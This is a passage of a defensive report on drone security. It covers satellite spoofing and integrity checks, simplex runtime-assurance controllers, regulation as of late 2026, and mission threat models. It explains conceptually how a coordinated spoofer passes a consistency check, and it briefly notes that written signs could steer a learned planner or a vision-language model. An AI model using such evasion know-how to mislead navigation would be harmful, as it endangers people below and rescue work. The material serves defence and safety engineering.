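Aircraft receivers check satellite signals with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can detect that the measurements are inconsistent, and with a sixth, it can identify which satellite is responsible.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with one satellite far to the east and one far to the west, shows how this works if a third satellite is directly overhead. When the drone moves east at constant height, the eastern pseudorange shrinks, the western one grows by the same amount and the overhead one barely changes. A clock error adds the same amount to all three. So, whatever the drone's position and clock error,

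**change in eastern range + change in western range − 2 × change in overhead range = 0**

If a fault in the eastern satellite adds 30 metres to its range, the check gives 30 instead of 0 and the receiver raises an alarm. To make the drone calculate a position 100 metres too far east, a spoofer subtracts 100 metres from the eastern range, adds 100 metres to the western one and leaves the overhead one unchanged. The check still gives 0, so the receiver raises no alarm.

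Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) was designed to detect broken satellites, which don't coordinate their errors. It can still catch a spoofer who counterfeits only some of the signals, and it adds no weight. But even against ordinary faults, it is less reliable on a drone in a city, where buildings can reflect several signals at once. The alarm limit for horizontal error in one common type of airliner approach is 556 metres, which would be far too large for a drone landing between buildings.

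Airliners also have a much better fallback. Their inertial systems typically drift by about one nautical mile an hour. That is about 150 metres in five minutes, compared with about 770 metres for the small drone in the earlier jamming example.

### A car's locked software and divided network

Secure start-up and signed updates carry over almost unchanged, because a parked drone, like a parked car, is safe if it does not start. The exception is a restart in flight. If the flight controller took 4 seconds to restart and check its software, a drone falling from 60 metres would hit the ground first. The manufacturer has to keep that check very short or provide a second controller that keeps running.

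Carmakers also separate the networks inside cars. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Carmakers now commonly place a gateway between internet-connected equipment and the brakes and steering. This works well because the brakes need almost no data from the entertainment system.

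A drone's companion computer is just as exposed, but it often runs the planner, which must send the flight controller a steady stream of set-points, so the gateway can't block the connection. It can accept only set-points within fixed limits on speed, tilt and height, and reject any attempt by the companion computer to change the firmware, the keys or those limits. An attacker who controls the planner can still choose a harmful route within the limits.

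### A plant's zones and its emergency stop

Industrial plants group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between zones. A drone company can do the same on the ground, with separate zones for office computers, the update server, ground stations and maintenance laptops. The false update at Quantum Systems, which spread to customers' servers, shows why the update server needs its own zone.

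The command link is harder to fit into this scheme because anyone in range can transmit to a drone, whereas an attacker usually has to get inside a plant or break into its network to reach a cable. Authenticated encryption therefore has to serve as the zone boundary, and even that does not prevent jamming.

An emergency shutdown removes power or closes valves when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. This works if the machine settles into a safe state without power, as many pumps and presses do. Cutting power to a drone in flight can make it fall, as in the two Amazon crashes. An emergency shutdown is still a good protection before take-off.

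A parachute is the nearest airborne equivalent, but the drone cannot control where it lands. A drone descending from 60 metres at 5 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second drifts about 120 metres. A parachute also needs some height to open, so it gives little protection during the last part of a landing.

An industrial plant's safety system should use its own sensors and computer, separate from the ones that run the process, and this feature is worth copying in drones. The separation must exist in practice, as attackers showed in 2017 when their Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network.

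### Zero trust

A zero-trust system checks the identity and permissions of every user or device, even those inside its network, gives only the access needed for the task, and keeps checking. Zero trust suits a drone company's staff accounts, fleet servers and maintenance tools. It would also replace MAVLink's single shared key with a separate identity for each device, so a camera could send pictures but not flight commands.

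A drone in flight may be unable to reach the server that decides who has access, but the operator can solve this by issuing permissions before take-off and having them expire after the flight. Deciding what to do after a refusal is harder. A drone will crash if its flight controller refuses data from its only gyroscope, whereas a document server can safely refuse a suspicious request. The controller also can't use signatures to check where the readings came from, because ordinary gyroscope chips can't sign them.

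A device can prove its identity and still report a false measurement, as a spoofed drone does when it signs its own false position. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a related case in mobile networks, whose control software relies on reports from phones. An attacker's phone can create a real disturbance and report it accurately. Every cryptographic check passes, but the network still makes the wrong adjustment. Zero trust carries over for people, devices and commands, but it cannot replace a second way of measuring the world.

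### The simplex design, step by step

Engineers use the simplex design to limit the harm a complex controller can do, because they cannot fully verify it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual form, in which engineers verify the safety controller and the switching logic but not the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the design for systems with learned components, because nobody can yet completely verify realistic ones.

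Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, worked the design out for a surveillance drone. For a drone with a learned planner, it has four parts:

1. The safe region contains every combination of position and speed from which the backup can still avoid a collision.
2. The monitor checks at fixed intervals whether any possible command from the planner could take the drone out of that region before the backup has a chance to act.
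3. The switch gives control to the backup if the answer is yes.
4. The backup is a simple controller that can keep the drone inside the safe region indefinitely.

Suppose the planner flies the drone at 10 metres per second towards a wall. The drone can speed up or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor runs ten times a second. Desai and colleagues make the monitor check two intervals ahead (0.2 seconds here), so that the backup runs at least once before the drone leaves the safe region.

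In the worst case, the planner accelerates towards the wall for those 0.2 seconds. The drone covers 2.1 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. The stopping distance is

**distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking)**

which comes to 12.1 metres. The switch must therefore act when the wall is 14.2 metres away, plus a margin for ordinary errors in position. If the monitor ran only twice a second, the distance would be 35 metres, and the backup would be in control for much of any flight through a city.

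The calculation doesn't depend on how the planner works, so even if a written sign caused the planner to steer the drone at the wall, the backup would still stop it in time.

To prevent rapid switching, control returns to the planner only in a smaller region, where no command could cause danger within two intervals. Desai and colleagues also applied the design to the battery. The backup lands the drone if two more intervals under the planner could leave too little charge to land. The planner regains control only when the charge is above 85%.

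### What the tests found

Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres. The backup controller took control 109 times to avoid a possible failure, and the main controllers flew the drone for more than 96% of the time. On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the unverified controller, which sometimes caused collisions, 24 seconds with only the backup, and 14 seconds with the simplex design, which switches between the two.

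There were also 34 crashes, or about one every three hours. In each, the monitor ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup as soon as the mathematical guarantee assumed. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system built to meet deadlines would prevent these crashes, but they had not tested this. An attacker could cause the same delay by overloading the processor, so the backup is safer on the flight controller than beside the planner on the companion computer. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses the simplex design to defend a drone against attacks that overload or block its systems.

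A newer version wastes less time. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, define a tube around a planned recovery path and prove that, after a switch anywhere inside it,

**deviation after *t* seconds ≤ e^(−γ*t*) × deviation at the switch**

The deviation combines errors in position, speed and attitude, and γ is the guaranteed rate of recovery. If γ were 2 per second, the deviation would shrink to 14% of its original size within a second. Disturbances such as wind can leave a small deviation.

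They tested this in 20 simulated quadcopter flights past an obstacle whose exact size the software did not know. The drone reached its goal every time, in 5.2 seconds on average. An older backup method also succeeded every time but took 6.7 seconds on average. A standard safety filter, which adjusts commands near the limit instead of switching, failed in all 20 flights. The faster drone also passed closer to the obstacle, at about 15 centimetres instead of 23, which leaves very little margin if its position reading is false.

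The backup can be too complex to verify in advance if the system runs safety checks during operation, though this takes more computation in flight. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use such checks and prove that neural networks that occasionally give unsafe commands can still keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding.

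Tests on real drones can leave sensing untested, although most of the attacks described earlier corrupt it. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a quadcopter reached 11 waypoints in each of two flights, with 10 moving obstacles in the first and 12 in the second. A safety filter predicted the outcome of several possible manoeuvres 1.5 seconds ahead. The obstacles were virtual, and the software received their positions and speeds directly, so the flights tested the manoeuvres but not the sensing.

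### When planner and backup share a false position

Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimator is trustworthy. If a spoofer breaks that assumption, all four parts can fail together. Suppose the monitor calculates the drone's distance to a wall from a map and the satellite position, and a spoofer has shifted that position so that the wall seems 20 metres further away than it is. The monitor is set to act when the calculated distance falls to 14.2 metres, but the drone hits the wall when the calculated distance is still 20 metres.

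Switching to the backup earlier would not help. If the drone's position reading is false, a backup that returns home flies to the wrong place, and one that hovers drifts. A false gyroscope reading tips the drone over regardless of which controller is in charge.

Al-Eryani worked out when a monitor can still work correctly under such attacks. If an attacker controls *q* of its measurements, the monitor must be able to tell safe from unsafe after losing any 2*q* of them. With three sensors that each measure the distance to the wall and one under attack, removing any two leaves one, so the condition holds and the two uncompromised sensors outvote the false one. With only two sensors, the monitor can detect that they disagree but not which is right, so it must either risk hitting the wall or abandon the flight.

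On a drone, the number of false measurements depends on which sensors the attacker can reach. One spoofer in range of three satellite receivers can falsify three measurements. But if the designer knows in advance that the attacker can't reach certain sensors, and those sensors are enough to judge safety, the system can tolerate false measurements from all the others at once. In Al-Eryani's mobile-network example, protecting three measurements raised the number of false ones the system could tolerate from two to six. The proof applies exactly only when the measurements have no random noise, so a drone would need extra margin.

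A laser range sensor could provide the protected measurement of the distance to the wall. A satellite spoofer cannot interfere with it, though an attacker with a suitable light perhaps could. The monitor can then act on the shorter of the two distances. This is the safe choice, but it lets an attacker force a switch at any time, the same weakness that let a thief trigger a landing in the earlier example.

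The backup also needs to work without satellite navigation. It could brake using the range sensor and motion camera, then descend slowly or leave the area. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) calls the time available for leaving the "escape time", during which the estimated position probably stays within a tolerable error. With the tilt error from the jamming example, a drone relying only on inertial sensors would be 5 metres off after about 24 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it could fly about 360 metres in that time. That may be enough to get away from a small transmitter, but not from interference that covers a region.

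The simplex design is probably the most useful of the borrowed protections for a drone with a learned planner, because it limits the effect of a bad decision whatever caused it. It needs at least one measurement that someone attacking the planner cannot reach, and a computer that always runs the backup controller on time.

### Standards and law in late 2026

Most security standards cover the machine they were written for, and small drones often fall between them.

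| Standard or rule | Main target | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326 and its European twin ED-202 | Aircraft that need a type certificate | A security assessment as part of airworthiness approval | In use, but few small drones need the certificate |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Cars and other road vehicles | Security engineering throughout a vehicle's life | Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
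| IEC 62443 | Industrial plants and their suppliers | Zones, controlled connections and graded security levels | Voluntary for most drone companies |
| EU Part-IS | Approved aviation organisations | A security management system and incident reports | In full application since 22 February 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with software or network connections | Secure default settings, updates and vulnerability reports | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
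| FAA Part 108 | US flights beyond the operator's sight | Operating, manufacturing and security requirements | Not yet final |

Part-IS, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees, covers airlines, approved aircraft manufacturers and the companies that provide Europe's drone traffic services. It does not cover the typical operator of a small drone. It could still protect that operator indirectly, because traffic services must manage the risk of someone altering their data.

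The Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to small drones. It exempts products certified under EU aviation safety law, but most small drones are not certified. From December 2027, companies that sell drones in the EU will have to ship them with secure default settings. Sellers of drones that use PX4 will then be legally required to secure the link, as the PX4 project already advises. Manufacturers already have to give authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

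The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposed Part 108 rule on 7 August 2025. The final version, due by 7 December 2026, has been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July, according to AVweb.

The final rules will probably resemble the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official saying that the public version is "very much what's coming". The proposal would require operators to protect their networks and devices from unauthorised access, and manufacturers to protect the aircraft's systems.

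Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes the proposed rules as performance-based, meaning they set a required result and leave the method open. The transport official said the department had taken its time partly to avoid tying the rule to technology that might soon be outdated. That is sensible, because a rule that named one anti-spoofing method could be obsolete in a few years. But a drone could then comply without a second source of position, unless the technical standards that the FAA accepts require one.

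There is even less guidance for learned planners. *GURU* reports that SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are still developing a joint standard for learned components.

### US limits on foreign-made drones

The United States also restricts drones by where they are made. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and critical components to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. According to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*, new models on the list generally cannot get the radio authorisation they need for import or sale. Models that were already authorised can still be sold and flown.

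Small toys are exempt. Drones on the Pentagon's approved Blue UAS list and drones that meet a domestic-content standard are exempt until 1 January 2028. A manufacturer can also get conditional approval by submitting a plan to move production to the United States. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported further exemptions on 18 November. The day before, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026) reported that the Pentagon opposed requests from DJI and Autel, both Chinese manufacturers, for the FCC to reconsider.

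Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also refused to authorise devices that contain certain digital components from companies named on the list. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace For U.S. Innovation* (2026) gives the definition. It covers parts that use digital timing signals of more than 9,000 pulses a second, so it includes almost any modern processor.

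The case for these limits is that a manufacturer keeps control over a drone after selling it. Thubron, in *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*, quotes the FCC's concerns about surveillance, data theft and "destructive operations over US territory". A laboratory can test a drone's current firmware, but the manufacturer can later send out a different version with a valid signature. None of the protections borrowed from cars helps if the attacker is the manufacturer, which holds the signing key. Excluding the supplier does help, and the rule on components also covers a risk that buyers find hard to trace.

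The main objection to the FCC's listing is that where a drone is made is a poor measure of its security. Mondaq's *Foreign-Produced UAS And Critical Components Added To FCC's Covered List* points out that the listing appears to cover drones that American companies make abroad, while generally sparing those that foreign companies make in the United States. According to *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, DJI and Autel are exceptions, and their drones would stay on the list even if they were made in the United States. AUVSI, an industry association that supported action against Chinese manufacturers, notes in Drones Magazin's *America can strengthen national security and allied supply chains* that the FCC went further than expected.

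DJI also objects that the government has not disclosed its evidence. Without it, outsiders can't judge how likely a hostile update is. The government's motives are also partly economic. In its decision to exempt the Blue UAS list, described in Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*, the Pentagon calls a strong domestic drone industry a matter of national security. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that a particular drone is unsafe.

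The limits don't protect against attackers who have no link to the manufacturer. An American drone with unsigned commands and one satellite receiver is as easy to hijack or spoof as a Chinese drone with the same design. Some of the rules could make drones less secure. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says any new variant of an authorised device needs a new authorisation, so a manufacturer on the list might be unable to sell a version with a better-shielded circuit board.

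The FCC has also proposed to stop imports of existing foreign models that it classes as "military-grade", including any with lidar. Lidar is one of the few sensors whose readings can contradict a spoofed position or a false obstacle in a stereo camera. The proposal drew more than 3,800 comments, nearly all opposed (TechRadar, *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*). Commenters are not a representative sample, but they include police and farmers who use these drones.

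The Blue UAS exemption is a better model because it depends on security testing as well as origin. Testing still has to continue after each update, and the buyer needs some control over which updates the fleet accepts. For foreign drones already in use, the urgent problem is keeping updates available. According to Steptoe, an FCC waiver allows them to receive software fixes until at least 1 January 2029. If the waiver lapses then, the drones can keep flying, but their manufacturers may no longer be allowed to fix newly discovered flaws.

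## Threat models for transport, logistics and disaster response

The new rules mostly leave operators to choose their own protections, and few can afford all of them. A threat model helps them choose because it starts from what could be lost on a particular mission. An abandoned flight usually only delays a parcel, but in a rescue it may leave someone in the water.

The table gives a threat model for each of three kinds of work. The attackers and protections listed are judgements, because there are few public records of real attacks on civil drones.

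| | Transport | Logistics | Disaster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Passengers, people below, accurate reports on roads and track | People below, medicines and parcels, customers' addresses | Survivors, rescue crews, the record of searched areas |
| Likely attackers | Saboteurs, extortionists | Thieves, vandals, extortionists | Few in peacetime, armed groups in a conflict |
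| Accidental causes | Faulty electronics, military tests | Unmapped obstacles, bad updates, dirty sensors | Damaged networks, crowded radio channels, military tests |
| Worst credible outcome | A passenger aircraft crashes in a city | A heavy drone hits someone | A team passes by a survivor, or a drone hits a helicopter |
| Fallback | Divert to a prepared site, or send an inspector | Land in a clear place and send the goods by road | Retreat to dry ground and search by other means |
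| First protections to buy | A second source of position, a separate backup controller, an energy reserve | Obstacle sensing, a way to pause the fleet, staged updates | A check of what the camera covered, a private radio link, a contact in air traffic control |

### Transport: inspection drones and aircraft with people aboard

A small drone inspecting a railway could damage a power line if it crashed, but a false report from the drone could do more harm. A train at 160 kilometres per hour that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.4 kilometres to stop. If the drone has wrongly reported the line clear, the driver may see an obstacle too late to stop.

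Small position errors also matter because parallel tracks are often only about 4 metres apart. A false shift of 5 metres can put a cracked rail on the wrong track in the maintenance record, and the cumulative-sum test described earlier would miss a steady shift just under 5 metres. Software can correct the error by counting the tracks in the drone's pictures or recognising numbered posts beside the line.

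The cheapest protection is a rule that a drone's report can stop trains but cannot by itself clear them to run. A forged "track clear" message then has no effect unless the signalling system also shows that the track is clear. An attacker could still stop trains by faking an obstacle, so the railway also needs to check reported obstacles quickly with a fixed camera or a slow-moving train.

Passenger and heavy cargo aircraft can do far more damage than smaller drones, and an attacker who wants publicity or a ransom has more to gain from attacking them. They can also carry better defences. Suppose an electric passenger aircraft cruises at 50 metres per second and always has a landing site within 10 kilometres. If it loses satellite navigation, it needs at most 200 seconds to reach a site and perhaps a minute to land, so a five-minute energy reserve is enough for one aircraft.

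An aircraft with an inertial system as accurate as an airliner's would reach the right site but might miss the landing pad, so the site needs its own landing aid, such as an authenticated radio beacon.

Interference across a city would send several aircraft to the same site. If each landing occupies the only pad for three minutes and three aircraft arrive together, the third has to wait six minutes, which is longer than its reserve lasts. The operator therefore has to limit how many aircraft depend on each pad or give each aircraft a larger reserve.

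### Logistics: parcels and medicines over homes

Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. In August 2026, Amazon had 11 sites and planned to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year (AVweb, *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities*, 2026). Zipline had made 2.5 million deliveries by July (Popa, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*, 2026). Zipline and Uber plan to reach a million a day (Zipline, 2026).

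At that scale, rare failures happen regularly. If one delivery in a million seriously injured someone, there would be an injury about every five and a half months at Amazon's present rate, and one every day at a million deliveries a day.

Repeated routes concentrate the risk around the base. If Amazon spread its flights evenly across its 11 sites and over a 12-hour day, a drone would leave each site about every 80 seconds. Ten minutes of interference near one base would then affect seven or eight departures and about as many returns. Thieves and vandals can also learn regular routes by watching.

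On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a battery caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators did not report an attack. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58, workers put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone hit it at 09:49. The second drone hit it while the crane operator was assessing the first collision.

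Amazon's next scan was due around midday. If scans are five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random time stays off the map for two and a half hours on average. More frequent scans shorten that delay, but the drone still has to detect new obstacles itself.

Amazon says that its MK30 drone can detect and avoid obstacles. However, two of them hit a stationary crane in daylight, with calm wind and 16 kilometres of visibility, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the agency's records. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that Amazon was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault, and that it added inspections for cranes. The drones may have followed their planned route, but they either failed to detect the crane or failed to avoid it. An attacker who deleted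 an obstacle from the map would create the same hazard, so better sensing protects against both accidents and attacks of this kind.

The Michigan crash involved a much smaller obstacle, a fibre-optic cable. An MK30 hit it on 20 November 2026 while taking off after a delivery to a home in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. According to Mint, the collision knocked off a propeller, and the drone went out of control and came down on a neighbour's garage. Again, nobody was hurt and no attack was reported.

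The FAA is investigating the crash. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) reported on 23 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) lists both agencies as investigating. According to AVweb, the MK30 checks that the drop area is clear before it releases a package. The customer saw, before the drone climbed, that it was under a wire, so the check may have covered the ground but not the path back up.

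A year earlier, another MK30 had clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, but it came down slowly. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) describes the fail-safe, a "safe contingent landing" that brings the aircraft down immediately. This helps only if the damaged drone can still descend under control, which the one in Michigan apparently could not.

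WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* reports that an empty MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kilograms). If it fell from the same height as a 1-kilogram drone, it would hit the ground with about 36 times the energy.

A 2024 drone-show accident in Orlando illustrates the worst credible outcome. The NTSB's final report, as reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), found that the flight area was misaligned by 59 feet (18 metres) and that the pilot had not updated the geofence. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy at about 72 kilometres per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery. These were set-up errors, but spoofing that shifted the drones by 18 metres could bring them just as much closer to spectators.

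Medical deliveries add a deadline. Zipline says it serves more than 5,000 hospitals, some of which may be waiting for blood. If a hospital can wait 60 minutes and a car takes 50, a car replacing a failed drone must leave within the first 10 minutes. The fallback therefore needs an immediate failure message, and a spoofed drone that keeps reporting normal progress could use up those 10 minutes.

Better obstacle sensing is probably a delivery company's best purchase after authenticated commands, which cost very little, because it addresses the kind of crash that has already happened. The next priority is a rule that pauses all flights on a route when a drone on it disappears without explanation. Such a rule might have saved the second drone in Tolleson, depending on how far it was behind the first.

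Staged updates come third. In the Amazon lidar crashes of 2024, one bad update brought down two drones within minutes. If a company with 1,000 drones installs each update on 1% of them first, a faulty or malicious version initially reaches only ten.

### Disaster response: searching when networks are down

Rescue teams use drones to look for people, map damage and carry supplies. A false report that nobody is in a building is less obvious than a crash, and may go unnoticed until it is too late to save anyone inside.

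Suppose a drone searches 1,000 blocks, 100 of which contain a survivor, and it detects 90% of the survivors in the blocks it photographs. It misses 10 survivors. If interference makes it photograph the wrong block a fifth of the time, it misses 28, 20 because it never photographs their blocks and 8 because it fails to detect them in the photographs of the other 80.

A second search would reduce the 28 to about 8 if the errors on the two flights were independent. If the same interference sent the drone to the same wrong blocks again, about 21 would remain. The team should therefore compare the pictures with a map to confirm the location before marking a block as searched. This is harder when a flood has covered the roads, though hills and tall buildings may still be recognisable.

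Losing satellite navigation can disable several drone functions at once. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a bulletin for crews including those fighting wildfires, lists geofencing, autonomous navigation, return to home, obstacle avoidance and photogrammetry, which builds maps from overlapping photographs. A search drone could therefore become unable to do its main task and lose its usual fail-safe, return to home, at the same time.

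The agencies issued the bulletin after an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026. The crewed aircraft was flying to Ruidoso to collect a patient when it hit a mountain in the dark, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) records US military "GPS jamming activities that encompassed the area around the accident flight".

The crew told air traffic control just after midnight that they had lost GPS. Controllers gave them headings and asked the military to stop jamming, and the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal within about seven minutes. The crew then said they could see Ruidoso and would land visually. At about 00:10, a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft hit the mountain about five minutes later.

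The NTSB's preliminary report documents the jamming and the loss of GPS but does not give a cause or draw any conclusion about how either affected the crash. Some accounts of the report go further. The Department of the Interior's bulletin cites it as confirming that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls the report the first in which the NTSB has held jamming to be a factor.

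The final report is due in 2027, and there are good reasons to wait for it. The crew had an official warning about the jamming, the night was clear, and the airport had a ground-based landing system. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026) quotes a retired airline pilot as saying that losing GPS "should not result in the loss of an airplane".

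Todd Humphreys, whose Texas team ran the 2012 drone test, thinks the army was probably jamming GPS around the range as a safety measure, to stop its own spoofing tests from misleading civil aircraft. Jamming is usually safer than spoofing, but it still takes away a navigation aid.

Rescue drones could have been affected too. The official notice warned that GPS might be unavailable up to 210 nautical miles (389 kilometres) away at 50 feet (15 metres) above the ground. The warning covers where GPS might fail rather than where failures were measured, but a drone team inside the area should still plan for an outage. Such notices are free to check. According to the bulletin, air traffic control can ask the military to stop a test during a safety-of-life mission. A drone team should keep that request in force until its aircraft have landed, even if the pilots think they can manage without GPS.

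The fallback also has to account for other aircraft over the disaster area. Many drones climb by default before returning home, which may put them in the path of a rescue helicopter. Before take-off, the team can agree on a height limit with the helicopter crews and choose dry landing places. The drone needs a camera and map to find those places without satellite navigation, and a private radio link to report back when the phone network is down.

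### Interference with aid work

Jamming and spoofing have already disrupted humanitarian flights in eastern Congo. UN investigators report that both occurred from late May to early August 2024, near areas controlled by M23 rebels and Rwandan forces (United Nations, 2024). The interference affected UN, humanitarian and commercial flights as well as surveillance drones. Rwanda denies backing the rebels, according to WIN Country.

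On 29 October 2024, a UN peacekeeping drone crashed after someone jammed its GPS. Shortly before, the rebels had warned the mission to stop using drones. Binnie notes in *Rwanda using electronic warfare systems in DRC* that the investigators' map shows the drone drifting off course after the jamming began. This is consistent with the drone losing track of its position, but it was over an active combat zone, so other causes are possible. Because it was a surveillance drone, the crash is only indirect evidence of the risk to rescue drones.

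The interference has continued. In March 2026, the UN mission's deputy head told the Security Council about systematic GPS jamming in urban areas, according to Africanews (2026). A UN researcher interviewed in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) said humanitarians were "really suffering" from such disruption. These accounts show that interference affects aid work, but they give no figures for failed deliveries or people missed in searches.

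### How the same fault ranks in each mission

A fault that is minor in one mission can be the most serious one in another.

| Fault or response | Railway inspection | Parcel delivery | Search after a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone lands at once | Dangerous on an open line | Good over a field, poor over a busy road | The drone sinks and the search stops |
| The position is wrong by 20 metres | A defect appears on the wrong track | The parcel lands in the wrong garden, or the drone hits a cable | The team marks the wrong house as empty |
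| The command link fails | The drone returns and inspects later | The drone returns with the parcel | The pictures may arrive too late |
| The operator grounds the fleet for two hours | Staff inspect by road | Parcels are late, but a patient may need the blood | Survivors may die |

If a parcel drone detects a possible attack over an empty field, it should land at once, because a false alarm does little harm. Landing on floodwater would destroy a search drone and end its search, so its software should accept more risk and try to reach dry ground. One suspicious reading might justify a second check, but not ditching the drone.

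An operator can load a map of suitable landing areas before the flight. The map is of little use if an attacker has falsified the drone's position, because the drone may look up the wrong place. The drone then has to find safe ground with its camera, and signs designed to mislead a vision-language model could influence its choice. A simple detector for water, people and traffic would provide a second check.

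### How common deliberate attacks are

Deliberate attacks on civil drones appear to be rare away from conflict zones, but the evidence is too poor to give a rate. The Department of the Interior's bulletin describes malicious jamming and spoofing as rare in the continental United States. FlightSafety's *GNSS interference a growing threat in the U.S* (2026) cites an FAA average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025. FlightSafety, which trains pilots, says most satellite-navigation interference occurs around conflict zones. These figures come from crewed aviation, so they don't show how often attackers target drones.

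If a company flew a million deliveries without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, with 95% confidence. At 6,000 deliveries a day, that would be up to six or seven attacks a year. If the company recognised only one attack in ten, the upper limit would be ten times higher.

US reporting rules make attacks easier to miss. According to WXYZ, operators must report incidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 in damage to property other than the drone. A spoofed drone that landed safely in a field, or sank in a river without hurting anyone, might never appear in the public record. Sources told WXYZ about an earlier Amazon emergency in Michigan, but Amazon has not confirmed another crash there.

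Many reported incidents also get no full investigation. Amazon says it reported the Waco cable strike to the FAA, but the NTSB classified it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING. That was reasonable for a cable strike with no injuries. If a drone drifted off course for no obvious reason, the same decision could leave spoofing undiscovered, because wind, a bad compass and pilot error can cause similar drift.

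Operators could improve incident records at little cost by saving data from every unexplained deviation, even when the drone lands safely. These data should include satellite signal strength, raw sensor readings and innovations, which are the differences between the navigation filter's predicted and actual measurements. A shared database would help operators see whether several companies' drones had drifted in the same place, though it would still miss attacks that left no trace in those data.

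### How far evidence from war zones applies

Attacks work by the same physics in war and peace, and military interference can spread well beyond its target, as it does around the Baltic. Civil operators near a conflict therefore have to treat such interference as a normal hazard.

The frequency of attacks in war is a poor guide to their frequency in civilian use. Armed forces have powerful transmitters, trained staff and a strong reason to stop enemy drones every day, while a thief who wants a parcel has none of these. War records are also incomplete. United Nations (2026) reports that telephone and internet blackouts in eastern Congo hindered the monitoring and reporting of incidents, so the places with the most interference may also have some of the worst data.

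The difference should affect what operators buy. A delivery company in Arizona should pay for obstacle sensing before an expensive anti-spoofing antenna. For an aid agency in Goma, where jamming is a known problem, a camera and map that let the drone return without satellite navigation are worth buying first.
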